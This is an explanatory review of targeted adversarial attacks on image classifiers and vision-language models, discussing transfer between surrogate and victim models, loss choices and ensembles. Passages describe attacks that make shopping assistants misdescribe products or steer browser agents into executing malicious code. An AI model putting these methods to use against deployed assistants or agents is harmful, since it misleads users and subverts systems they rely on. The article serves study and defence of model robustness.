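# Adversarial attacks aimed at one specific output: whether they transfer and whether they are practical in deployment

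## What does it mean to optimise an attack for one target output?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model responds wrongly to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they added faint noise to photographs until AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled several different photographs as ostriches. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies such attacks as "evasion", meaning that the attacker alters only the input and not the trained model.

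Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits in random noise until they were hardly readable, and the model still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial noise less than a tenth as strong brought accuracy to zero. The difference lies in the direction of the changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from the simplest case, a model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If noise moves each of n values by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the effects add up and the output moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Random noise moves about half the values the wrong way, so its effects mostly cancel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.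 Whether this linear account carries over to deep networks is still disputed. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists several rival hypotheses and calls the cause an open question.

### Two objectives and a budget

To find the right direction, the attacker needs a loss, which is a number that is small when the model's output matches a given answer and large when it does not. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on correct answers, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. In the notation used here, x is the image, δ is the noise, f is the model, L is the loss, y is the true answer and t is the answer the attacker wants.

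An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, so it raises the loss on the true answer:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the output the attacker chose, so it lowers the loss on that output:

$$\min_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

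The condition on the right is the perturbation budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that any number of pixels may change, each by up to a fixed limit. Work on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, often sets this limit, ε, at 16 of the 255 brightness levels, about 6% of the range.

Targeted and untargeted attacks have almost the same mathematical objective. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives one-step versions that differ only in a sign and a label. The survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues does not sort attacks by this distinction because an attacker can so easily swap one objective for the other. But the attacks differ greatly in how many outputs count as success. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted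 attack succeeds if the model outputs any of the 999 wrong classes, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the chosen one. Carlini and Wagner accordingly treat the untargeted attack as a shortcut for trying every target and keeping the one that needs the smallest change to the input.

Targeted success rates also depend on how the target is chosen, so two rates can describe quite different tasks, even on the same images. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) chose each target label by hand to be far in meaning from the true one.

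The usual way to solve either problem is projected gradient descent. For a targeted attack it goes as follows. The attacker runs the current picture through the model and computes the loss on the chosen answer. The gradient of that loss indicates, for every pixel, whether making it a little brighter or a little darker would bring the loss down. The attacker moves every pixel a small step that way, pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, and starts again from the altered picture. In symbols, with step size α:

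$$\delta \leftarrow \text{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta),\, t))\big)$$

The untargeted version has a plus sign and the true answer y. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single large step, which is quick but crude. Attacks on current systems take many small steps. For example, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) ran 15,000 rounds per image.

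A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, so t can instead be a piece of text, with the loss measuring how unlikely the model is to produce it word by word. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues use embeddings, the lists of numbers into which an image encoder condenses a picture. They move the embedding of the altered photo towards that of a target picture or phrase. The attacker then controls what the model takes the picture to show, but not how it words its answer.

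### Surrogate and victim

Each step of this procedure uses a gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access, which NIST describes as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. The companies that run the best-known assistants do not publish their models' weights, so an attacker targeting those systems has black-box access and sees at most the outputs. Such an attacker can compute the noise on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and then send the finished image to the victim, the deployed model under attack. The noise has transferred if it also works on the victim.

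Definitions of "black-box" differ. NIST includes attackers who query the victim model and learn from its answers. The survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues calls this grey-box and reserves "black-box" for attacks that rely only on surrogates. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses the strictest definition, in which the attacker sees none of the victim's outputs while making the noise.

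Papers also differ in how they calculate the transfer rate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) counts only images that fool the surrogate. If 80 of 100 altered images fool the surrogate and 20 of those also fool the victim, the rate is 25% by this definition but 20% as a share of all attempts.

### Four ways for noise to be specific

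Suppose a seller on an online marketplace wants shopping assistants to describe a nylon backpack as leather. The seller uses two open models to compute noise and adds it to the listing photo. How specific is that noise?

The perturbation may be specific to an output, so that it can produce "leather" but not "waterproof". It may be specific to an image, so that it does nothing when the seller copies it onto a photo of shoes. It may be specific to certain models, so that it fools the two open models but no others. It may also be specific to the prompt or context, so that it works when a shopper asks what the bag is made of but fails when the shopper asks which of three bags to buy, or when the photo appears in a crowded page of search results.

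An attack can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the noise works on four commercial assistants and under any question a shopper is likely to ask, but only on this photo and only for "leather". The attack is then general across models and prompts, but specific to its image and output. This example is invented, but similar attacks have been published. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues got an assistant to recommend the watch they had picked out of three. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), the attacker is a merchant who controls only their own product's image, though in the formal set-up the merchant also knows the page layout.

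Published attacks also differ in whether the attacker chooses the output and in how widely the attack works. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single noise pattern that causes errors on most natural images and on several networks, but the attacker does not choose which errors. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024), Luo, Gu and colleagues altered a picture so that a vision-language model would answer "unknown" to any question a user asked. The attack worked across many prompts, but success fell to nearly zero when they changed the image as well as the prompt, and also on models of a very different design. Between two related models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, success was around 10%.

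| Axis | The seller's noise (invented) | Universal perturbation | "Unknown" image of Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | one concept | any error | one exact text |
| Input image | one photo | most photos | one photo |
| Model | several assistants | several networks | little beyond the model attacked |
| Prompt | many questions | no prompt involved | many questions |

The last column needs a caveat. Luo and colleagues optimised for variety in prompts and for nothing else, and they expected that existing methods for the other axes would combine with theirs. An attacker usually gets generality on an axis by putting variety on that axis into the optimisation. In their case this means adding up the loss over a set of prompts $p_1, \dots, p_k$ for the same target text T:

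$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{i=1}^{k} L(f(x+\delta,\, p_i),\, T)$$

Noise computed with a single prompt transferred poorly to other prompts. Summing the loss over many images gives a universal perturbation, and summing it over several surrogate models makes transfer more likely.

Recent papers have begun to test the axes one at a time. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) reports separately on changes to the web page, the user's request and the underlying model. *GhostPrompt* (2026) optimises text instead of an image, and tests whether the text still works when users pair it with different images.

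Papers use "transfer" and "generalisation" inconsistently, which causes confusion. Szegedy and colleagues called success on a second network "cross model generalization". The survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues treats transfer between models as one kind of "generalisation", while *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) uses "cross-data transferability" when the same noise works on new images. So a critic who objects that an attack "will not generalise" may mean that the seller's photo will fail on a commercial assistant, or that the seller's noise will fail on a photo of shoes. The first objection can be tested by trying the same image on another model, and the second by adding the noise to another image on the original model. An attack can pass either test and fail the other. "Transfer" is best kept for success on a victim model of noise computed only on surrogates, and "generalisation across inputs"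 for success on images or prompts not used in the optimisation.

### How narrow is the target?

An attacker can sum the loss over many images or prompts, but has no reason to sum it over outputs when the attack has a single target. Attacks described as "targeted" still vary widely in how many different outputs count as hitting that target.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error. A narrower target is a class, which is one label from a fixed list. A concept is harder to pin down, because many wordings express it. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), noise changes a model's description of a photo from "a military tank" to "an ambulance", but "an emergency vehicle with a red cross" would presumably have served as well. Someone, or often another language model, must therefore decide which replies count. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on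 Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) also separates attacks that replace the content of the whole picture from fine-grained ones, which change the answer to one question and leave the rest of the content as it was. The seller's "leather" target is fine-grained, since the assistant must still see a backpack.

Fewer outputs count as a success when the target is an exact phrase. Luo and colleagues count a success only if the model's entire output equals the target text. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) is a little more lenient and accepts the phrase, or a close variant from a prepared list, anywhere in the reply. Its targets include web addresses, which would be useless to the attacker if paraphrased.

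The target at the far end of the range is an action by an agent, a model that operates a computer or browser on a user's behalf. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) optimises part of the screen so that the agent writes a whole malicious program, typically several lines long, in the format that its software can execute. *AgentHijack* (2026) applies a stricter test, counting an attack only if the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for instance with a configuration file modified or a service stopped. An action is not always a narrower target than a phrase, though. An agent that picks one of a dozen labelled items on a web page has fewer possible wrong answers than an ImageNet classifier. An attack on an action also depends on a chain of further steps after the model's reply, all of which must go as the attacker intends.

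Success rates depend heavily on what the experimenter counts as success. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered photographs of ten public figures to make each pass for each of the other nine, 90 images in all. Four commercial models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended one in only 22% to 54%. Liu and Lao scored 6,615 pairs of replies, with and without noise. The noise changed the reply in 66.4% of pairs, left some trace of the chosen target in 0.756%, and produced the target phrase verbatim in two pairs. Part of that drop comes from their method, which passes the noise through a second network that erases some of the message. Even so, the 66.4% figure is a poor measure of how often the attacker got the chosen output.

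### The objection

Adversarial examples have long met with the response "so what?", as Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues acknowledge. Against attacks on one specific output the complaint takes a more definite form:

1. The attacker tunes the noise to one target output.
2. Noise tuned in this way does not transfer to other models or generalise to other inputs.
3. Attackers lack access to the weights of the deployed models they want to affect.
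4. So an attack optimised for one target output is impractical against deployed systems.

Premise 2 makes two claims, which support the conclusion in different ways. If tuned noise does not transfer, the conclusion follows from premise 3, because the attacker can compute noise only on surrogates and that noise fails on the victim. The claim about other inputs supports the conclusion only if the attacker has to reuse the same noise on images or prompts that were not used to compute it. Critics seldom state this assumption.

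## Why does a chosen target transfer less well than a mere error?

A classifier gives every possible picture a label, which divides the space of all pictures into regions, one for each label. These regions meet at the model's decision boundaries. Adding noise to a picture moves it through this space. An untargeted attack works on a victim model if the picture ends up anywhere outside the victim's region for the true label, while a targeted attack works only if it ends up inside the victim's region for one particular label. Models built for the same task agree fairly well on where the true label's region ends, but less well on which labels lie beyond it.

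### Two models that disagree beyond the boundary

Suppose a picture consists of only two values, x₁ and x₂, and two models score three classes as follows. Each model outputs the class with the highest score.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 − x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
| Model B | 1 − x₁ | x₁ − 0.5x₂ | x₁ + 0.5x₂ |

Both models give the original picture, (0, 0), scores of 1, 0 and 0 for classes 1, 2 and 3, so both output class 1. An attacker who can inspect only model A wants class 2 and adds the noise (0.6, 0.6). Model A's scores become 0.4, 1.2 and 0, so it outputs class 2 as planned. Model B's scores become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, so the error transfers, but model B outputs class 3 instead of the attacker's target.

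Raising x₁ counts against class 1 in both models, so both make an error. But a positive x₂ favours class 2 in model A and class 3 in model B. Even with stronger noise in the same direction, at (6, 6), model A still outputs class 2 and model B still outputs class 3. Weaker noise can fail to cause any error in model B. At (0.35, 0.35), model A outputs class 2, but model B still outputs class 1 because its boundary lies slightly further out in that direction.

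In this example, no noise could make both models output class 2, because model A does so only when x₂ is positive and model B only when x₂ is negative. The example is extreme in this respect, since the target regions of real models overlap at least partly.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) attacked single models with the same images at several resolutions. Forcing a chosen label took only modestly more noise than causing any error, and the difference shrank as the resolution rose. So a region that the model labels as the target usually lies close to the original image. Transfer is difficult because that region may lie in a different direction on the victim than on the surrogate.

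### Five ImageNet models in 2016

Liu and colleagues were the first to measure how often target labels transfer between large image classifiers. They used three ResNets, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, and two networks of different designs, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet. They selected 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, computed noise on one network and tested the altered photographs on the other four.

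Untargeted noise caused errors on the other networks in 61% to 95% of cases. Targeted noise always produced the target label on its own surrogate, but did so on another network for only 0 to 4 photographs out of 100. Faint noise doesn't explain this, because the typical change to a pixel value was about 23 of 255 brightness levels, more than the maximum of 16 that is common today. When Liu and colleagues raised it to about 31, the best result was still only 5%. With changes of one or two levels, even untargeted noise hardly transferred, and the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the photographs correctly. Both results match the behaviour of the invented models at (6, 6) and (0.35, 0.35).

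They also compared the gradients of the five networks. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For any two of the networks, the average cosine was between 0.01 and 0.04. A small step that raises the target's score on one network therefore barely changes that score on another. This is consistent with targeted noise failing to transfer, but it makes it surprising that untargeted noise does transfer.

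To explain why a chosen target transfers less well, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks gave to altered versions of a photograph of an anemone fish. Each map covered a plane with two directions of alteration, one along VGG-16's gradient and the other random. On all five networks, the region labelled "anemone fish" was a small patch around the original photograph, and the edges of the five patches lined up well. Following VGG-16's gradient soon led out of the patch on every network, even though the other networks' gradients pointed in different directions. Far from the photograph, the labels differed from network to network, even among the three ResNets. No map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attacker moving within this plane could not have reached most targets.

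The networks agreed on some of the wrong labels beyond the edge of the true label's region. The first wrong label along the gradient was "orange" on all three ResNets. When untargeted noise from VGG-16 fooled two networks at once, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, far more than chance would produce with 999 wrong labels available. A few common wrong answers cannot explain this. The most common, "jigsaw puzzle", made up at most 15% of any network's answers, and two networks giving it independently at that rate would coincide on it only about 2% of the time. A likelier explanation is that untargeted noise pushes an image into the region of a neighbouring label, and models share some of these neighbours. Liu and colleagues hand-picked targets far in meaning from the true label, which were less likely to be shared neighbours.

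### What several surrogates changed

Liu and colleagues then computed noise on four networks together and kept the fifth as the victim. If $p_i(t \mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that surrogate i gives to the target label, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; -\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \, p_i(t \mid x+\delta)$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The table shows success on each victim, with noise from a single surrogate (the range over the four possible surrogates) and from all four together.

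| Victim | Any error, one surrogate | Any error, four surrogates | Target label, one surrogate | Target label, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The targeted noise from four surrogates was stronger, at about 30 brightness levels, but noise of that strength from a single surrogate had achieved almost nothing, so the gain came from the variety of surrogates. To score well on the combined objective, the picture has to move to a point that several networks classify as the target, which rules out many of the points that only one network classifies that way. On a map drawn for the attack that left out ResNet-101, that network had its own target region, much smaller than those of the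 four surrogates but centred on almost the same point.

The lower figures in the table, for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, are more relevant to an attack on an unknown system, because those victims had no closely related models among the surrogates, while each ResNet victim had two. The team also sent its images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model or training data. Of 100 targeted images made with VGG-16 alone, 57 received labels unrelated to the photograph, but only 2 received labels close to the target. With four surrogates, the numbers were 76 and 18. The researchers had to judge closeness by eye because Clarifai used its own set of labels. Even so, some targeted noise had already transferred to a deployed system by 2016.

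### How much do models agree?

Maps drawn around one photograph are weak evidence for a general account, but other work supports the part about the first boundary. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries and found them close together in arbitrary directions, not just in those an attacker would choose. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) suggests that agreement declines further out. It describes a "student" model trained to imitate several others and then used as a surrogate. Noise made in a single step transferred well from the student, while noise made in many steps, which travels further from the original picture, transferred less well. The student had copied the nearby boundaries but not the distant ones. These findings concern boundaries between inputs. For attacks on a model's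 internal representations, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) finds that the models' internal geometry also matters.

Models disagree about wrong labels less than the invented example suggests. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) sorts transfer results into three kinds: the victim is not fooled, makes the same mistake as the surrogate, or makes a different mistake. On three datasets of small images, each with ten classes, most of the victims' errors were the same mistake, and the more often noise fooled a victim, the more often it produced the surrogate's label.

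In one test with targeted noise, two networks with the same design and starting weights, trained on the same images in a different order, still made different mistakes on about 20% of the images. Stronger noise led both networks to make the same mistake on more images, but it did not reduce the number on which their mistakes differed. Waseda and colleagues attribute the different mistakes to faint patterns that people do not notice but that models use to recognise a class. Noise added to a photo of a cat may contain some patterns typical of dogs and others typical of frogs. A model that relies more on the dog patterns will output "dog", while one that relies more on the frog patterns will output "frog". In the invented example, x₂ is a pattern that the two models use in opposite ways.

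Targeted attacks transferred much more often in these results than the 0% to 4% on ImageNet. Part of the difference probably comes from the number of labels. With ten classes, each image has only nine wrong labels, so two models that both misclassify it will often choose the same one. A targeted transfer rate therefore means little without the number of possible outputs.

*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains the gap through the data instead of the boundaries. Different models tend to classify pictures correctly when they resemble the training pictures of a class, and unreliably when they resemble none. An untargeted attack therefore only has to make a picture unlike others of its class, while a targeted attack has to make it resemble the target class closely enough that different models all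 assign it to that class. Zhu and colleagues adjusted surrogates so that their gradients pointed towards typical pictures of the chosen class. Noise that aimed a photo of a tree frog at "corn" then began to look like corn, and targeted success on other models rose by up to 40%. The improvement supports their account, but it also implies that weak attack methods caused some of the gap in older experiments.

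### Eighteen models in 2018

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, repeated the comparison with 18 ImageNet models from seven design families. They generated noise on each model and tested it on the other 17, which gives 306 pairs of surrogate and victim. They started from 1,000 random photographs, left out those that a model already misclassified, and attacked each of the rest with no target, with a random target, and with the label the model considered least likely as the target.

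Untargeted noise transferred far better than targeted noise. The scoring favoured targeted attacks by counting a transfer if the target was anywhere among the victim's five most likely labels, so the gap for the top label must be wider. Most multi-step methods reached the chosen target almost every time on the surrogates themselves, so the difficulty again lies in transferring to a second model.

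An attacker's choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of target, because transfer depends heavily on model family. For ResNet, VGG and a third family called DenseNet, untargeted noise transferred almost perfectly between versions with different numbers of layers, but often much less well to other families. Su and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this to identify the design of a hidden model, by sending it noise made for different families and seeing which works. VGG models were the exception, because noise made on them transferred better than noise from any other family, with or without a target. This may be because later designs grew out of VGG's simple structure.

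Transfer was also sometimes one-sided. Noise made on VGG-16 worked well on Inception-v2, but not the other way around. Overall similarity between two models cannot explain this, because it is the same in both directions.

### Will this particular image work?

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, resolve the puzzle by looking at single images. An altered image fools the victim model if one of that model's decision boundaries lies between the original and the altered version. Noise made on another model moves the image to a different point, so the outcome can differ. They argue that an attacker needs to know whether a particular image will work, and transfer rates do not show this.

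In their first experiment, the attacker knew the victim's design and training data but not its weights. They trained a surrogate and 100 victims of the same design on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, varying only the random starting weights. They made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 digits and calculated the share of victims that each altered image fooled. They counted a transfer as targeted if the victim gave the same wrong label as the surrogate.

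On MNIST, an altered digit caused an error in about 8% of victim models on average, and about 2% gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. The error rate typically had a spread of 2 percentage points among the 100 versions of one digit and 18 points across all digits, so the choice of starting digit mattered much more than the version of the noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the averages were 36% for any error and 23% for the same label. Almost two thirds of the errors there matched the surrogate's label, compared with a quarter on MNIST.

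An average like the 0.23 is of little use to an attacker because it doesn't show how the successes are spread across images. The same figure would result if every image fooled 23 of the 100 victims, or if 23 images in 100 fooled every victim and the other 77 fooled none. In the first case, the attacker's odds are equally poor with any image. In the second, the right image is certain to succeed, but the attacker can't identify it from the average.

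Testing images in advance on a copy of the victim is an unreliable remedy. Katzir and Elovici trained two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights, made matching sets of altered images on each, and compared the results on the same 100 victims. The two sets agreed in about 80% of cases, but mostly because neither image had fooled any victim. When they excluded images that fooled no victim, agreement fell to 27% for any error and 14% for the same label. They also took the digits made on a neural network and tested them on random forests, a different type of victim that combines the votes of many decision trees. The average share of victims fooled rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but an image's success on one type of victim was only weakly correlated with its success on the other (0.24).

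They conclude that transfer is not much of a threat where failure has serious consequences. A traveller trying to get past an airport's face recognition, for example, would not accept even an 80% chance of success. This argument holds for that traveller but not for an attacker who can fail without serious consequences. The low rates are also partly due to the attack method, which looks for altered images very close to the surrogate's boundary. Such images resemble the noise (0.35, 0.35) in the invented example, which fooled model A but not model B.

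Elovici later helped show that some prediction is possible. In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) made noise on one surrogate, then used three others of different designs to rank the altered images by how likely they were to fool an unknown model. In their ImageNet tests, between 20% and 60% of all altered images fooled the victim, depending on the pair of models, compared with at least 93% of the top-ranked 5%.

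This weakens the claim that prediction is practically impossible, at least for an attacker who can choose among many photographs. An attacker who has to use one particular photograph can only rank different versions of the noise added to it. That may help little on some tasks, since Katzir and Elovici found a small spread among versions of the same digit. Levy and colleagues expect their method to work for chosen targets too, but they tested it only on untargeted attacks.

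## How much of the gap comes from weak attack methods?

In 2016, Liu and colleagues found that noise crafted on one ImageNet model to produce a chosen label almost never produced that label on a second model. Perhaps the models label images outside the true label's region so differently that no attack could do much better. An attack can also miss a region that both models assign to the chosen label, for instance by stopping at the first point where the surrogate model outputs that label. In that case, a better method would raise the success rate on the same models.

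### Longer runs and a simpler loss

Around 2020, papers on targeted transfer typically stopped after 20 rounds of optimisation or fewer, a limit carried over from untargeted attacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) showed that untargeted noise reaches its best transfer rate that quickly, but targeted noise takes many more rounds.

They also changed the loss. A classifier computes a raw score z, called a logit, for every label, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability $p_t$:

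$$L_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

The derivative shows how strongly the loss pulls the target's score upwards. It is −0.5 when the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.5, but only −0.01 at a probability of 0.99. Attacks soon reach such probabilities on the surrogate, and the gradient fades away. The logit loss leaves out the softmax:

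$$L_{logit} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

The pull now stays constant, so the target's score keeps rising long after the surrogate has started to output the target.

Fading gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because the usual update rule uses only the gradient's signs, which stay the same when the gradient shrinks. The gradients of cross-entropy and the logit loss also point in different directions. Cross-entropy pushes down the other labels' scores, mainly those of labels the surrogate still rates as likely, and the victim may rate different labels as likely. Zhao and colleagues suspect that suppressing other labels is also why a third loss, from Carlini and Wagner, transferred worse than the logit loss.

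The table shows how often noise computed on a ResNet-50 produced the target label on three other networks. The test used 1,000 photographs and limited the noise to 16 brightness levels.

| Victim | Cross-entropy, 20 rounds | Cross-entropy, 300 rounds | Logit loss, 20 rounds | Logit loss, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
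| Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |

On DenseNet-121, the new loss alone added 2 percentage points and the longer run alone added 16, but together they added 46. The attack took only about three seconds per image.

Even the figures in the first column are mostly well above the 0% to 4% from 2016. All these attacks randomly resized and padded the picture in every round, which makes the noise less likely to depend on quirks of the surrogate. Targeted transfer stayed poor when Zhao and colleagues instead used only momentum or only small shifts of the picture.

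The choice of surrogate still mattered a great deal. With the same loss and 300 rounds, noise made on VGG-16 reached at most 13% on any other network, and noise made on Inception-v3 reached at most 5%.

In one of three harder tests that followed, the attacker used several surrogates, none of them similar in design to the victim. Both losses did better than with a single surrogate, and the logit loss did far better than the other. The easier test common at the time, in which some surrogates were similar in design to the victim, had hidden this difference, with both losses at about 88% after 100 rounds.

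Zhao and colleagues also chose target labels by how likely the model rated them for the unaltered photograph. When they targeted the second-ranked label, cross-entropy succeeded in 90% of cases and the logit loss in 84%. For the label ranked last, the rates were 25% and 53%. Low-ranked labels were harder to target with either loss, but much of the difficulty that earlier papers measured came from the loss function they used.

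The last test was on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels for a picture. Using four surrogates of different designs, the attack produced the target label for 18 of 100 altered photographs with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy. With each loss, 51 photographs lost their correct label. The scoring favoured the targeted attack, which succeeded if the target appeared anywhere in the list, while an untargeted attack succeeded only if the true label was absent from it. Liu and colleagues had also reached a count of 18 on Clarifai in 2016, with stronger noise.

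### A slightly robust surrogate

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) kept the logit loss and the 300 rounds but changed the surrogate to adversarially trained ResNet-50 models. In adversarial training, a model learns from altered pictures with their correct labels until small alterations no longer fool it. A robustness parameter sets the size of those alterations. At 0.1, an alteration spread evenly over a picture would change each pixel value by less than a tenth of one brightness level.

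The test set contained one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, each with a randomly assigned target. The attacked models included ViT, a transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions rather than to predict ImageNet's labels.

| Robustness parameter of the surrogate | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
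| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The success rates in this table can be compared reliably only with each other. An ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with the same loss reached 43.6% on Inception-v3 here but 9.4% in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, so implementation details can matter as much as the method. Within the table, the surrogate made more difference than the loss did. Plain cross-entropy on the 0.1 surrogate succeeded on VGG-16 59% of the time, compared with 40% for the logit loss on the ordinary surrogate.

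To find out why, Springer and colleagues looked at the last layer before the output, where a network condenses a picture into a list of features. They altered 990 photographs so that each one's features on the surrogate matched those of a target picture, and repeated this with ten different targets. They then measured how closely the features matched on the victim. With VGG-16 as the victim, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 for an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 for one with a robustness parameter of 0.1, and 0.33 again at 5. For ViT, the figures were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09.

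Two ordinary networks can give the same labels while sharing few features. A slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every victim in the test. Springer and colleagues speculate that a very robust network doesn't use many of the faint patterns that ordinary networks depend on, so noise made on it doesn't change them. More robust surrogates did better against adversarially trained victims.

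These improvements do not simply add up. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports results for a basic momentum attack with and without random resizing. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack without resizing produced the target on 0.2% of images for Swin, another transformer, and on 0.6% for Inception-v3. Resizing raised these rates to 0.7% and 1.2%. With a robust surrogate, the rates were 2.7% and 5.2% without resizing, and resizing lowered them to 1.8% and 3.6%. An attacker who uses the standard recipe on a robust surrogate may therefore make the attack worse. The near-zero rates from the ordinary ResNet-50 also show that an old method still rarely achieves targeted transfer in newer experiments.

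### Training a network to produce the noise

Before the logit loss, the most successful approach was to train a model for each target. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, trained a generator, a network that receives any photograph and outputs noise for one fixed target. During training, a second network with frozen weights processes both the altered photographs and real photographs of the target class. The generator learns to make the first set of outputs, P′, resemble the second, Q:

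$$L = KL(P' \,\|\, Q) + KL(Q \,\|\, P')$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. Further terms apply it to rotated, cropped and recoloured copies, and match how similar the pictures are to one another. The aim is to make the pictures resemble the target class as a whole, not just cross one model's decision boundary.

With VGG-19 as the surrogate, noise from these generators made ResNet-50 output the target label in 47.07% of cases, averaged over ten targets. The best earlier generator had reached 17.09%, and the best attack that optimised each image separately had reached 5.4%. The result is more striking because VGG networks had been poor surrogates for such attacks.

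Training each generator took 50,000 photographs to alter, 1,300 photographs of the target class and 20 passes through the data. The target photographs needed no labels other than their class, and altering paintings instead of photographs during training worked almost as well (44.47%). Once trained, a generator makes noise for a new picture in a single step. An attacker with one fixed target needs only one generator, but covering every ImageNet label would take 1,000.

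The attacks on individual images in that comparison did not use the logit loss. In a 2021 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues tested their logit attack against the generators, with DenseNet-121 as one of the victim models. From a single ResNet-50, the generators reached 79.6% and the logit attack 75.9%. From four ResNets together, the logit attack led by 99.4% to 92.9%. With half the noise budget, the logit attack led in both settings, by 44.5% to 37.5% from one ResNet and by 92.6% to 63.2% from four. Zhao and colleagues think the generators' noise depends more on recognisable patterns of the target class, which need a larger noise budget to appear. High targeted transfer therefore did not require resource-intensive training, at least between these related designs.

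### Planting the target everywhere

*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, AAAI 2025) gave a more specific account of why noise that works on the surrogate can fail on the victim. It mapped which parts of an altered picture most affected each network's score for the target. In one example, the picture showed a flower and the target was "marmoset", a small monkey. The lower part of the flower most affected the marmoset score on the surrogate, VGG-16, while the score on ResNet-50 depended on an area further to the lower right. The attack failed on ResNet-50 and two other victims.

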